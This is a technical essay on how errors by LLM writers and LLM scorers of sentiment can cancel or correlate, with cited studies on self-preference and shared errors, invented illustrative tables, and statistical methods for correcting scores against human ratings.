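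The findings on self-preference therefore don't predict the direction of sentiment errors. A model might score familiar text higher, whether the review is angry or happy. Or it might overrate the strength of feeling in its own wording, which would lower the scores of angry reviews and raise those of happy ones. The little evidence available doesn't fit the first possibility. In Vera Pichardo's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated its own survey answers 0.23 points too low on a five-point scale, while GPT-4o, an unrelated model, rated them 0.15 points too low.

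Prompts rarely describe how a 0.6 should sound, so a model relies on its own association between numbers and wording, both when it writes text to a target score and when it scores text. If it uses the same association for both tasks, its writing and scoring errors can cancel. Related models may have similar associations. *Play Favorites* suggests that models with a common architecture or training data might share an "evaluation lens".

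### How two errors cancel

Suppose a researcher asks a model for a review with a score of 0.60, and the model writes this:

> The lamp is bright, sturdy and simple to put together. I'd have liked a longer cable.

Readers rate the review 0.75 on average. The researcher then asks the same model to score it, and the model returns 0.60. In the formula from the section on the synthetic product reviews, the scorer error is −0.15 and the writer error is +0.15:

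score − target = (0.60 − 0.75) + (0.75 − 0.60) = 0

The score is 0.15 too low, but it looks perfect to a researcher who has only the target. Other scorers might give the same review these invented scores:

| Scorer | Score | Gap from the target (0.60) | Gap from the readers (0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the review | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| A related model | 0.63 | +0.03 | −0.12 |
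| A model that reads the scale as people do | 0.75 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| A lenient model | 0.85 | +0.25 | +0.10 |

The model that wrote the review is the best of the four scorers when measured against the target, but the worst when measured against the readers. Using the target also makes the one accurate scorer appear to have a positive drift of 0.15. Correlation doesn't reveal the problem either, because if the model writes every review 0.15 too positive and scores every review 0.15 too low, its scores match its targets perfectly. Word lists can hide errors in the same way, as when *SENSESHIFT* used VADER for both training and testing.

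The example assumes that scoring exactly reverses writing, which isn't true of real models. On average, GPT-4o-mini scored its own product reviews above their targets, and Claude Haiku scored its own survey answers below theirs. If the writing and scoring errors had cancelled completely, both average errors would have been zero.

Vera Pichardo suggests that Claude's low ratings came from its sampling settings. Claude chose its words partly at random when writing but always took the most likely token when rating, so it may have written an answer as a 4 and then rated it a 3. He didn't test this. Claude's ratings were 0.66 points too low for answers with a target of 2 and close to correct at the ends of the scale, which random word choice doesn't obviously explain. Perhaps Claude's idea of a 2 when writing was close to its idea of a 1 when rating. The rating step probably caused some of the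 harshness, because Claude also misrated 9 of 69 human-written answers, 8 of them too low.

### Employer reviews written by Claude and by people

If a model has its own reading of the scale, it should recover the target scores of its own texts better than an unrelated model does. Gelman and Hastings's study of employer reviews, introduced earlier, tests this, although they designed it for another purpose.

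Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote reviews to match eleven target scores, then Claude and GPT-4o scored them. Each review listed pros and cons, with up to 40 words for each. One review's pros were a lift that worked on most days and a water cooler that was usually full, and its cons included manipulated data and severe burnout. Claude scored it 0.15 and GPT-4o 0.10.

The human-written reviews came from Glassdoor. The researchers filtered 10.8 million reviews down to the 1.8 million that contained terms such as "toxic", "fraud" or "pay", then drew 385 of those at random. One expert rated these for signs that an employee might harm the company.

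| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's reviews: mean absolute error | 0.089 | 0.090 |
| Claude's reviews: largest error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Glassdoor reviews: mean absolute error | 0.254 | 0.251 |
| Glassdoor reviews: largest error | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Claude's advantage on its own reviews was 0.001. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.004 or less for that difference, so a true advantage of more than about 0.01 is unlikely. These results give no sign that Claude read the scale in a way that GPT-4o did not.

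These results don't rule out a reading of the scale that both models shared, since nobody rated Claude's reviews. Absolute errors could also hide a difference between the models. If Claude's scores were all 0.09 too low and GPT-4o's all 0.09 too high, their average absolute errors would still be equal. The writing prompt also specified ordinary sentiment, while the scoring prompt specified "insider threat sentiment", which may have changed how Claude used the scale.

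Both models' errors were almost three times as large on the Glassdoor reviews. One possible reason is that Claude's reviews were easier to score. A compression program shrank them by a factor of 4.2, against 2.6 for the Glassdoor reviews, which shows that they were more repetitive. Text written to express a given score may also contain fewer irrelevant remarks and less irony than reviews by real employees.

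Another possible reason for the higher error on the Glassdoor reviews is that the human targets came from one person. The expert corrected six scores after the researchers examined the largest disagreements, and smaller mistakes may remain. But random mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the difference. The mean squared error rose from about 0.01 on Claude's reviews to 0.09 on the Glassdoor ones. If the expert's random errors had a standard deviation of 0.15, they would add 0.15², or about 0.02, roughly a quarter of the rise. Explaining all of it would take a standard deviation of about 0.28, more than a whole level on the expert's five-level guide.

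The guide is a stronger candidate, because the models never saw it. It put common complaints, such as low pay, between 0.6 and 0.8, since they suggest little risk to the company. A model scoring ordinary sentiment might give such a review 0.35. The expert's score could also be lower than the models'. One software developer wrote that the company paid very well but that no amount of money was "enough". The expert saw a critical risk and gave the review 0.12, while GPT-4o gave it 0.75 and Claude 0.85. As ratings of sentiment, the models' scores seem more reasonable than the expert's.

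The expert could separate these explanations by rating Claude's reviews with the same guide. If the models' errors on those reviews also rose to about 0.25, easier text could not explain the contrast. Having the models rescore the Glassdoor reviews with the guide would show how much of the error came from the missing instructions.

### What agreement between two scorers shows

Hastings and colleagues tentatively inferred that the positive drift in their Supply-Word reviews came from the writing rather than the scoring, because GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o gave the reviews very similar scores. But the two models could also give similar scores if they shared a bias.

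Hastings and colleagues also call the comparison with GPT-4o's scores "apples to oranges", because the two models may understand sentiment slightly differently. Agreement between the models is stronger evidence the more they differ. But they can score individual reviews slightly differently and still share a large bias.

Related models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Having the same developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers in its largest comparison, of 349 models, and about 2 points more in a comparison of 71 models. Unrelated models also agreed substantially when both were wrong, and more accurate models shared more errors, so a second scorer from another developer is only partly independent.

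Other studies report similar overlap between models from different developers, but shared errors are easy to overestimate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The forecasts were for yes-or-no questions, where even forecasters with no shared bias would all miss the same surprises. Sentiment studies have a similar problem when a review misses its target score. Every scorer's gap from the target then includes the writer's error, so the gaps are correlated even if the scorers have nothing in common.

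Comparing the scorers with people avoids this problem. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three models and three people rate legal analyses. On comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people, where 1 is perfect. Each model's scores correlated only weakly with the people's average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the models shared a pattern of their own. That may be right, but the people agreed so little that their average was noisy, and even a perfect judge's scores could hardly have correlated with it above about 0.5.

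*REGARD* (Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues, 2026), a study closer to sentiment scoring, found a milder version of the same pattern. It asked 19 models for their views on 500 people, places and events from the post-Soviet region. GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B then scored how favourable each response was, from 0 to 1. The two scorers differed from each other by 0.094 on average. On 300 responses that people had also rated, the average of the two scorers differed from the people's average by 0.167. In one extreme case, a diplomatically worded response about Uzbeks in Kazakhstan got 0.90 from the scorers and 0.43 from people. Only three people rated each response, so some of the larger gap is noise, but the scorers' agreement with each other clearly overstated their agreement with people.

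Even though the argument from agreement fails, its conclusion may be correct. GPT-4o-mini showed no positive drift on the students' survey answers, which suggests that the drift on the product reviews came from the writing. Vera Pichardo's data point the same way for a different writer model:

| | 69 answers written by a person | 345 answers written by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Claude matches the target | 87% | 73% |
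| GPT-4o matches the target | 83% | 75% |
| Claude and GPT-4o match each other | 81% | 86% |

On the human-written answers, each model matched the target slightly more often than it matched the other model. On Claude's answers, the models matched each other much more often than either matched the target. One possible explanation is that Claude's writing often missed its targets and both models scored it accurately. Another is that both models misread machine-written text in the same way, which can't be ruled out because no person rated Claude's answers. The targets for the human-written answers came from a single researcher, so those percentages are also uncertain.

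### A crossed design with human readings

A *crossed design*, in which every scorer scores every writer model's texts, could separate these explanations if people also rated the texts. Several models would write reviews of the same products, with the same target scores and writing instructions. Each model would then score every review in a separate prompt, without being told who wrote it. Several people would rate each review using the same scale and instructions as the models. The set should also include reviews written by people.

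In these invented results, A1 and A2 are related models and B comes from another developer. The models wrote their reviews to a target sentiment score of 0.60, and the human-written reviews had no target.

| Written by | Readers' average | Scored by A1 | Scored by A2 | Scored by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| A2 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
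| People | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Without the readers' averages, every model seems to score its own reviews perfectly, and A1 and A2 also seem to score each other's accurately. A1's scores for B's reviews are 0.17 below the target, and B's scores for A1's reviews are 0.17 above it, but these gaps don't show which model is wrong. The readers' averages show that A1 scores 0.15 too low in every row, while B scores only 0.02 too high.

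A1 makes the same error whoever wrote the review. If the writer model has the matching error, the two models share a reading of the scale, and the scorer's error is hidden. This can happen even when the scorer treats related text like any other text. Testing the scorer on human-written reviews that people have rated should reveal the error.

Favouritism would produce a different pattern, because the error would depend on the author. One way to measure the effect of scoring its own text is to compare A1 with B on two sets of reviews:

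own-text effect = (A1 − B, on A1's reviews) − (A1 − B, on human-written reviews)

In the table, this is (0.60 − 0.77) − (0.55 − 0.72) = 0. If A1 had scored its own reviews 0.70 instead of 0.60, with all else unchanged, the result would be +0.10.

Both scorers read the same reviews, so this formula doesn't use the readers' averages. A researcher could use it to detect special treatment of a model's own text without human ratings, as long as each scorer's error stays about the same across the scale. The formula would miss any leniency towards machine-written text that A1 and B shared. The researcher would need human ratings to detect that leniency or to find out which scorer is closer to human readers.

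The experiment wouldn't have to be very large. The errors on the synthetic product reviews had standard deviations of about 0.07 to 0.13. With a standard deviation of 0.10 and 100 reviews in each group, the own-text effect would have a standard error of about 0.02 at most, which is small enough to detect an effect of 0.05.

### Studies that come close

No sentiment study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have combined all the parts of this design. Gelman and Hastings and Vera Pichardo each used one writer model, and neither had people rate the machine-written texts. *REGARD* has many writer models, two scorers and human ratings, but the researchers deliberately did not use the scorers as writers. Some of the writers belong to the Qwen family, though, so breaking down the Qwen scorer's errors by writer family would at least test for an effect between related models.

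The same group made a similar choice in a larger study, *VIBE* (Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues, 2026), in which six models wrote about 2,613 people, countries, organisations and other subjects. A Qwen model scored most of the texts, and a Gemma model scored those written by Qwen. This avoids self-preference, but it also removes the comparison that would show whether a model reads its own text differently. The Qwen scorer's ratings of valence, or how positively a text portrayed its subject, correlated at 0.954 with a second scorer's and, on 325 subjects, at 0.944 with people's. These correlations show that the scorers ordered the texts much as people did, but they would be just as high if all of a scorer's ratings were shifted by the same amount. People's scores also came from emotion labels that the researchers converted to numbers, so they are a poor standard for what a 0.6 should mean.

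*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) also has texts from three models, two model scorers and two human raters, but it supports its use of GPT-4o as a scorer by correlating its scores with the human ones. The correlations averaged 0.75, ranging from 0.57 for sadness to 0.89 for surprise. The scores measured how strongly a text expressed an emotion, not how positive it was.

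In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge model and people rated the quality of work that participants had produced with help from GPT or Claude models. The judge's average was 0.33 points above the people's for the GPT group (3.85 against 3.52) and 0.16 above for the Claude group (3.56 against 3.40). The raters didn't know which model had helped, so the comparison is a fair check for uneven leniency. But with only one judge, the study can't show whether the difference came from the judge's relationship to a model or from some feature of the text. A second judge from another family might have shown the same gap. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) would suggest so, since it found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text.

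The closest published pattern is in *CSWBench* (2026), a test of creative writing that mixes languages. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote and evaluated texts. The researchers subtracted the average score of three human raters from each evaluator's score to compare the differences for texts by the evaluator itself, by its family and by unrelated models. The GPT evaluator showed signs of favouring its family in one of the story formats, but leaving out its scores for GPT-written texts didn't change the ranking of the models. A sentiment study could use the same subtraction and add a target score for each text to measure the writer error as well.

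## When the scorer is weaker or stronger than the writer

The writer and the scorer can also differ in capability. A company might have a cheap model write its test reviews and an expensive one score them, or the other way round. A weak scorer may miss what a capable writer only implies. Here is an invented hotel review:

> The hotel generously let us share our room with a family of mice.

Most readers would rate this near 0.10, but a scorer that takes "generously" literally might give it 0.80. The studies below mostly keep the texts the same and change the scorer, so they don't test this case directly.

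### Three effects of changing the scorer

Replacing a weak scorer with a stronger one can affect the scores in three ways:

| Effect | Invented example | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer gross mistakes | The review about the mice drops from 0.80 to 0.10 | The largest errors |
| A different reading of the scale | Mild praise rises from 0.60 to 0.70, and mild criticism drops from 0.40 to 0.30 | The slope |
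| A different average lean | Every score rises by 0.05 | The mean |

If most of the gross mistakes are scores that are too high, removing them lowers the mean, which can look like a change in the scorer's lean. The median change in score is less sensitive to a few large corrections.

In practice, changing the scoring model has had mixed results. When Hastings and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o, the largest errors disappeared but the average score stayed at 0.74. In *The signal is the ceiling*, GPT-4.1-mini predicted baseball fans' ratings less accurately than GPT-4.1, but the newer GPT-5.2 was no more accurate than GPT-4.1.

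Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call the general problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". When a result changes with the judge, the cause may be a more capable judge, a different bias, or just a different way of processing the output. They tested judges of several sizes on four datasets. Moving from Qwen3 1.7B to Qwen3 32B raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on pairs of answers designed to mislead judges, but hardly changed it on a broader set of pairs (78% and 77%). On 200 single answers with three-level labels, the task closest to sentiment scoring, accuracy fell from 60% to 53%, which could be due to chance.

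### Why the gap from the target can grow

A stronger scorer can be further from the target scores on average and still be more accurate. Suppose a weak model writes 100 reviews, and human readers find every one 0.08 more positive than its target. When the same model scores them, it matches the target on 97 reviews and scores the other three 0.60 above it. A stronger model gives every review the readers' rating, which is 0.08 above the target.

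| | Weak scorer | Strong scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute gap from the targets | 0.018 | 0.080 |
| Root mean square gap from the targets | 0.104 | 0.080 |
| Mean absolute gap from the readers | 0.093 | 0.000 |

On the first measure, the stronger scorer looks more than four times worse than the weaker one, even though it agrees perfectly with the readers. It does better on the second measure, but only because of the weaker scorer's three large mistakes.

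A larger gap isn't evidence of better scoring either. A stronger model that scored reviews 0.08 too high would produce the same gap on reviews that readers placed exactly at their targets.

### Judging answers that have a key

The effect of capability is easier to measure when a computer can check the answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used maths problems, general-knowledge questions and programming tasks. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers measured how accurately the models judged pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

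Models that were better at a task were also better at judging answers to it. The correlation between task performance and judging performance was 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for general knowledge and 0.90 for code. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer from a pair, it was right 97% of the time on maths, 84% on general knowledge and 85% on code. For the smaller Qwen2.5 3B, the figures were 84%, 41% and 49%.

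However, the design produces some of this pattern automatically, because one of the two answers is always the judge's own. A judge that always chose its own answer would seem accurate whenever it was good at the task. Against Mistral 7B on maths, Qwen2.5 72B had a judging accuracy of 98.8%, but chose its own answer every time that answer was wrong. The published percentages imply that this happened on at most about four problems, so these errors barely lowered its accuracy.

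Judging was harder when the other model was more capable. This table shows the judging accuracy of Qwen2.5 72B, with ties counted as errors:

| Other model | Maths | General knowledge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 98% | 91% | 94% |
| Mistral Small | 89% | 76% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 60% | 42% |

Chen and colleagues call self-preference harmful when a judge chooses its own wrong answer over a right one. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but, when wrong, tended to choose their own answer more often, especially on maths and general knowledge. Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answer 86% of the time on maths and 73% on general knowledge. These averages give each of the seven other models equal weight, regardless of the number of cases. On general knowledge, Qwen's rate was 100% against Llama 3.2 1B but 21% against GPT-4o. Perhaps the small Llama model's right answers were often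 lucky guesses with unconvincing explanations.

The study also lacks a control for ordinary mistakes, such as the one that Roytburg and colleagues used.

Chen and colleagues then found that reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference for all five models they tried, on all three tasks. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 32B chose its own wrong answer over a right one. In the last column, the judge is a version of the model trained to reason at length.

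| | Verdict only | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 71% | 56% | 35% |
| General knowledge | 76% | 57% | 56% |
| Code | 50% | 30% | 5% |

The first two columns compare the same model on the same answers, so they are the cleaner test. The long-reasoning judge is a different model that also wrote its own answers, so the mistakes in those answers may have been easier to recognise.

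A judge's own ability also affects how it marks other models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, judges marked other models' answers by comparing them with their own answers. They overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct, and they underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong.

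### What changes without an answer key

A model judging a maths answer can redo the calculation, and more reasoning gives it more chances to find a mistake. Sentiment scoring has no calculation to redo, though reasoning may help with the parts of the task that have a right answer, such as whether a remark is sarcastic or whether a complaint is about the product. Reasoning can't establish whether people would rate a review 0.60 or 0.70, because that depends on how people use the scale.

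Reasoning didn't help in a study that took its right answers from people's judgments. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and counted the most common choice among 100 people as correct. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the accuracy of their majority vote from 72.0% to 69.2% and made their errors more alike.

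The link between skill and judging is also harder to test for sentiment, because the equivalent skill would be writing a review that readers place at its target score, and measuring that requires human ratings. Chen and colleagues expect self-preference to follow similar patterns in subjective tasks, but they tested only choices between two answers, not numerical scores. Their results are a good reason to expect fewer gross misreadings from a stronger scorer, but a much weaker reason to expect that human readers would also give 0.60 to a text it scores at 0.60.

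### Whether capable models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so researchers need a measure that allows for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. For example, two independent models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3). If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.43. The full measure also uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options.

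Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a separate test with nine judges, a judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after an adjustment for accuracy.

Other studies count how often models make the same mistake, or correlate their errors:

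| Study | Measure | Result | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correlated Errors*, 71 models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 33% |
| *Correlated Errors*, 349 models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 13% |
| Kohli, nine judges | Average correlation between two judges' errors | 0.39 | 0.06 |

The figures for independent errors in the first two rows assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. They rarely are, so people would probably also agree on wrong answers more often than this.

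*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* uses a stricter comparison. It took the most confident errors of Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and no text, and checked how often language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong rating. They did so 96% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if each had followed its usual pattern of errors. Results were similar for each developer's more expensive model (95% against 52%), although two of those three models were older than their cheaper counterparts. The sample was only 84 ratings, and human raters had disagreed on most of the ones where they could be compared, so some of the "errors" may reflect questionable labels.

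The closest result to graded sentiment comes from the résumé test in *Correlated Errors*. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The researchers rated some of the same pairs, and a model's error was its rating minus theirs. For two models of average accuracy from different developers, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. It was only about 0.02 higher when the models shared a developer.

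Noise in the human ratings inflates this correlation, just as a writer model's errors do when two scorers share a target. If the models' own errors are independent with variance *v* and the human ratings have noise with variance *h*, the correlation is

*h* / (*h* + *v*)

This reaches 0.65 when *h* is about 1.9 times *v*, and halving *v* then raises it to 0.79. More accurate models can therefore appear to share more errors even when they share none. This effect may explain part of the reported link between accuracy and shared errors in graded ratings.

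There is less research on sentiment itself. *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis* (2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with smaller sentiment classifiers and concluded that their decisions were probably not independent. The models are old and gave labels rather than scores. More recently, models from three developers agreed on more than 98% of the French and Japanese reviews described earlier, including many they probably got wrong.

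### Using another developer's model as a check

Another developer's model is only a partly independent check. Kohli estimates how many independent judges would be worth as much as *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. By the same formula, two judges with that correlation are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and two with the résumé study's correlation of 0.65 are equivalent to 1.2. Even when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

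Choosing a model from a different developer doesn't reliably help. GPT-4o's errors had a correlation of 0.44 with GPT-4o-mini's and 0.59 with those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between other pairs, although the panel had just two same-family pairs.

None of these correlations measures a shared tendency to score too high or too low on average, because correlation ignores constant shifts. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that an error common to all evaluators survives averaging and can't be seen in their scores.

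Models from different developers can be biased in the same direction. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models all rated lower than people on average in six of the seven sets of graded ratings, and so did the developers' more expensive models. Perplexity's Decider, which was fine-tuned largely on labelled examples, rated lower than people in four sets and higher in three. A scorer trained differently may therefore be a better check on the average rating than another general-purpose model. But the language models also made 87% of the Decider's most confident errors, so scorers with different biases can still make the same mistakes.

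A second model is more useful for finding large errors in the scores of individual reviews. If the two models' scores for a review differ by 0.50, at least one of them must be 0.25 or more away from the readers' rating, whatever that rating is.

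## How to detect and correct the errors

Two scorers can agree and both be wrong, and a target sentiment chosen before a text was written may not match it. Most corrections therefore start with a sample of texts that people have rated.

### Choosing texts for people to rate

Suppose a language model has scored 10,000 product reviews for a company, and the average score is 0.74. The company draws another 200 reviews at random from the same source, has the model score them, and asks people to rate them on the same scale. The raters follow the same instructions as the model and don't see its scores.

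A random sample is what the company needs to correct the average. But most of its reviews are favourable, so the sample contains few harsh ones. The company therefore adds reviews with low and middling scores until each part of the scale has at least 50. It should top up mixed and long reviews in the same way, along with reviews by each writer model if models wrote some of them. These are invented results:

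| Model's score | Reviews in the random sample | Reviews after topping up | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | 16 | 50 | −0.04 |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 34 | 50 | +0.14 |
| Above 0.65 | 150 | 150 | +0.08 |

The model scores the worst reviews slightly too low and those in the middle far too high. A single correlation would not show this pattern. The average error in the random sample is +0.08. Averaging over all 250 reviews would give +0.07, because the added reviews overrepresent unhappy customers.

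The table groups reviews by the model's score because grouping by the human rating makes even an unbiased scorer look too generous at the bottom and too harsh at the top, as the baseball comments showed. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.12, the average of 50 errors has a standard error of about 0.017, so the −0.04 is only just distinguishable from zero.

If the company can afford 600 ratings, one rating for each of 600 reviews gives a more precise estimate of the average error than three ratings for each of 200. Errors differ from review to review, and only more reviews can average out that variation. Repeated ratings of some reviews are still useful because they show how much readers disagree.

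### When the ranking is right and the numbers are wrong

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, show that a model can rank answers well and still give them the wrong scores. They used 4,501 ratings by workers who judged AI answers to tasks from their own occupation. The workers rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 meant just usable without edits. Lyu and Thompson scored the same answers with 33 set-ups of models from six families, varying the prompts, examples and fine-tuning.

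All 33 set-ups ranked answers better than chance, but their average scores were all biased. Twenty-nine scored lower than the workers, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the lowest, at 3.23 points too low. The workers found 61% of the answers acceptable, while the models' figures ranged from 3% to 98%.

A model can have a small average error and still get the share of texts above a cut-off wrong. One set-up of GPT-OSS 120B scored answers only 0.12 points too high on average, but it passed about 17 percentage points more of them than the workers did, because many of its scores bunched near the cut-off. These are ratings of quality, but the same could happen with sentiment. A company that reports the share of reviews above 0.70 should compare both that share and the average score with the human figures.

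### Correcting an average

In the company's random sample, the model's scores are 0.08 too high on average. The corrected average for the 10,000 reviews is 0.74 − 0.08 = 0.66.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general method. For *N* unrated texts and *n* rated ones, with scores *s* and human ratings *h*,

corrected mean = (1/*N*) Σ *s* − (1/*n*) Σ (*s* − *h*)

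The first sum covers the unrated texts and the second covers the rated ones. The standard error is

√(variance of (*s* − *h*) / *n* + variance of *s* / *N*)

If the standard deviation is 0.12 for the differences and 0.30 for the scores, the standard error is √(0.0144/200 + 0.09/10,000) = 0.009. The second term is small because there are many unrated reviews. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.64 to 0.68.

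The company could also ignore the model and average the 200 human ratings. If those ratings have a standard deviation of 0.28, the standard error is 0.020, more than twice that of the corrected estimate. Matching the corrected estimate's precision with human ratings alone would take about 970 of them. The formula for the correction predates language models, and survey statisticians call it the difference estimator.

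The method doesn't require an accurate or unbiased scorer, but its basic form has two conditions. The rated texts must be a random sample from the same population as the unrated ones, so ratings of human-written reviews can't correct scores for model-written ones. The company must also choose the scorer without using the rated sample. If it tries twenty prompts on the 200 reviews and keeps the one with the smallest error, the measured error will probably be too small. The corrected mean estimates the average rating these raters would have given, so different raters could lead to a different correction.

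With a poor scorer, the interval can be wider than the one from human ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adjusting how much the scores count:

corrected mean = average *h* + *λ* × (average *s* of unrated texts − average *s* of rated texts)

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 leaves only the human ratings. With the best *λ* and a very large number of unrated texts, the variance is 1 − *r*² times that of the human average, where *r* is the correlation between scores and ratings. A stronger correlation therefore lowers the variance, while a constant lean in the scores has no effect because the subtraction removes it.

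In the company's example, *r* is about 0.92 and the scores remove 84% of the variance. In Lyu and Thompson's data, even calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in workers' ratings. Using those scores helps about as much as collecting 9% more ratings, which fits their finding that this kind of correction improved precision only slightly.

The method corrects the average but not the individual scores. Subtracting 0.08 from every score leaves the standard deviation of the errors at 0.12. In the invented table, it would make the scores of the worst reviews 0.12 too low and leave those of middling ones 0.06 too high. It can also distort comparisons between products, because a popular product and an unpopular one may need different corrections, in which case each needs its own rated sample.

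The same approach works for shares. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the subtraction to yes-or-no labels and proves that the result is unbiased for samples of any size. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) instead uses a judge's two error rates, which researchers can estimate from human labels. Suppose a model recognises 90% of positive reviews but also calls 30% of the other reviews positive. If half the reviews are positive, it reports 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. Solving the same equation backwards recovers the 50%:

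(0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50

### Recalibrating individual scores

A researcher can correct individual scores by fitting a line to the rated texts and using it to convert each new score. In the baseball study, fans whose comments GPT-4.1 scored as 6 gave an average rating of 7.4, and fans whose comments it scored as 10 gave an average of 9.9. Adding the average error of 0.96 to every prediction would have raised the 10s above the top of the scale. The line 3.65 + 0.625 × prediction matches both averages, but it turns a prediction of 0 into 3.65, which seems far too high for a comment with nothing good in it.

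*Monotone recalibration* (isotonic regression) can fit a curved relationship between scores and human ratings. It replaces each score with the average human rating of the texts that received it. If a higher score would get a lower average than the score below it, the method merges the two groups. This flexibility requires more human ratings, especially where scores are sparse.

*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a straight-line correction with a more flexible neural network. The judge's scores were 0.71 points too high on average. Both methods brought the average to within 0.08 points of the reference, with either 100 or 1,500 reference scores. With 100, the straight line also reproduced the spread of the reference scores about twice as well as the neural network. But a straight line can't fit a curved error, however many reference scores it has. The reference scores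 came from GPT-4, so the study shows how well the methods match one model's scores to another's, and human ratings may be noisier.

Neither method can separate texts that have the same score. If a model gives 0.85 to both a good review and an excellent one, recalibration will give both the same new score. This makes heaping harder to correct than a constant bias.

Recalibration can also create positive drift when the texts change. Suppose a scorer has no bias, only random errors with a quarter of the variance of the human ratings. A shop with an average rating of 0.80 fits a line to its reviews. Because of the random errors, the line has a slope of 0.8:

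corrected score = 0.80 + 0.8 × (score − 0.80)

This is the best straight-line prediction for that shop, because an unusually low score there is partly due to chance. If another shop with an average rating of 0.30 uses the same line, its corrected average is 0.80 + 0.8 × (0.30 − 0.80) = 0.40. The scorer was right on average before the correction, which made its average score 0.10 too favourable. A new writer model or a new kind of product can cause the same problem, so a recalibrated scorer needs a new rated sample whenever the texts change noticeably.

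### Adding features of the text

A line or curve treats all texts with the same score alike, although a scorer may misjudge long reviews in one way and short ones in another. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, add such features to the correction. They assume that people's ratings of a text depend on an underlying score, and that the judge's underlying score is related to it by

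judge's score = *β* × human score + *γ*₁*x*₁ + *γ*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a feature, such as length, and each *γ* measures how much more that feature raises the judge's scores than people's. Cut-points convert an underlying score into a probability for each rating on the scale.

The method first finds the probability the judge gives each rating, either from its token probabilities or by sampling 50 answers with written reasoning. It then turns these probabilities into one underlying score per text and chooses the *β*, *γ*s and human cut-points that best predict the human ratings.

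The researchers tested six judges, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on 2,780 rated answers and 5,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. Even without features, and with only 20 to 320 human labels, the corrected judgments were more accurate than the raw ones and their probabilities were more realistic. An ordinary logistic regression also beat the raw judgments, so part of the gain comes from using human labels. Putting rated examples in the prompt worked poorly by comparison.

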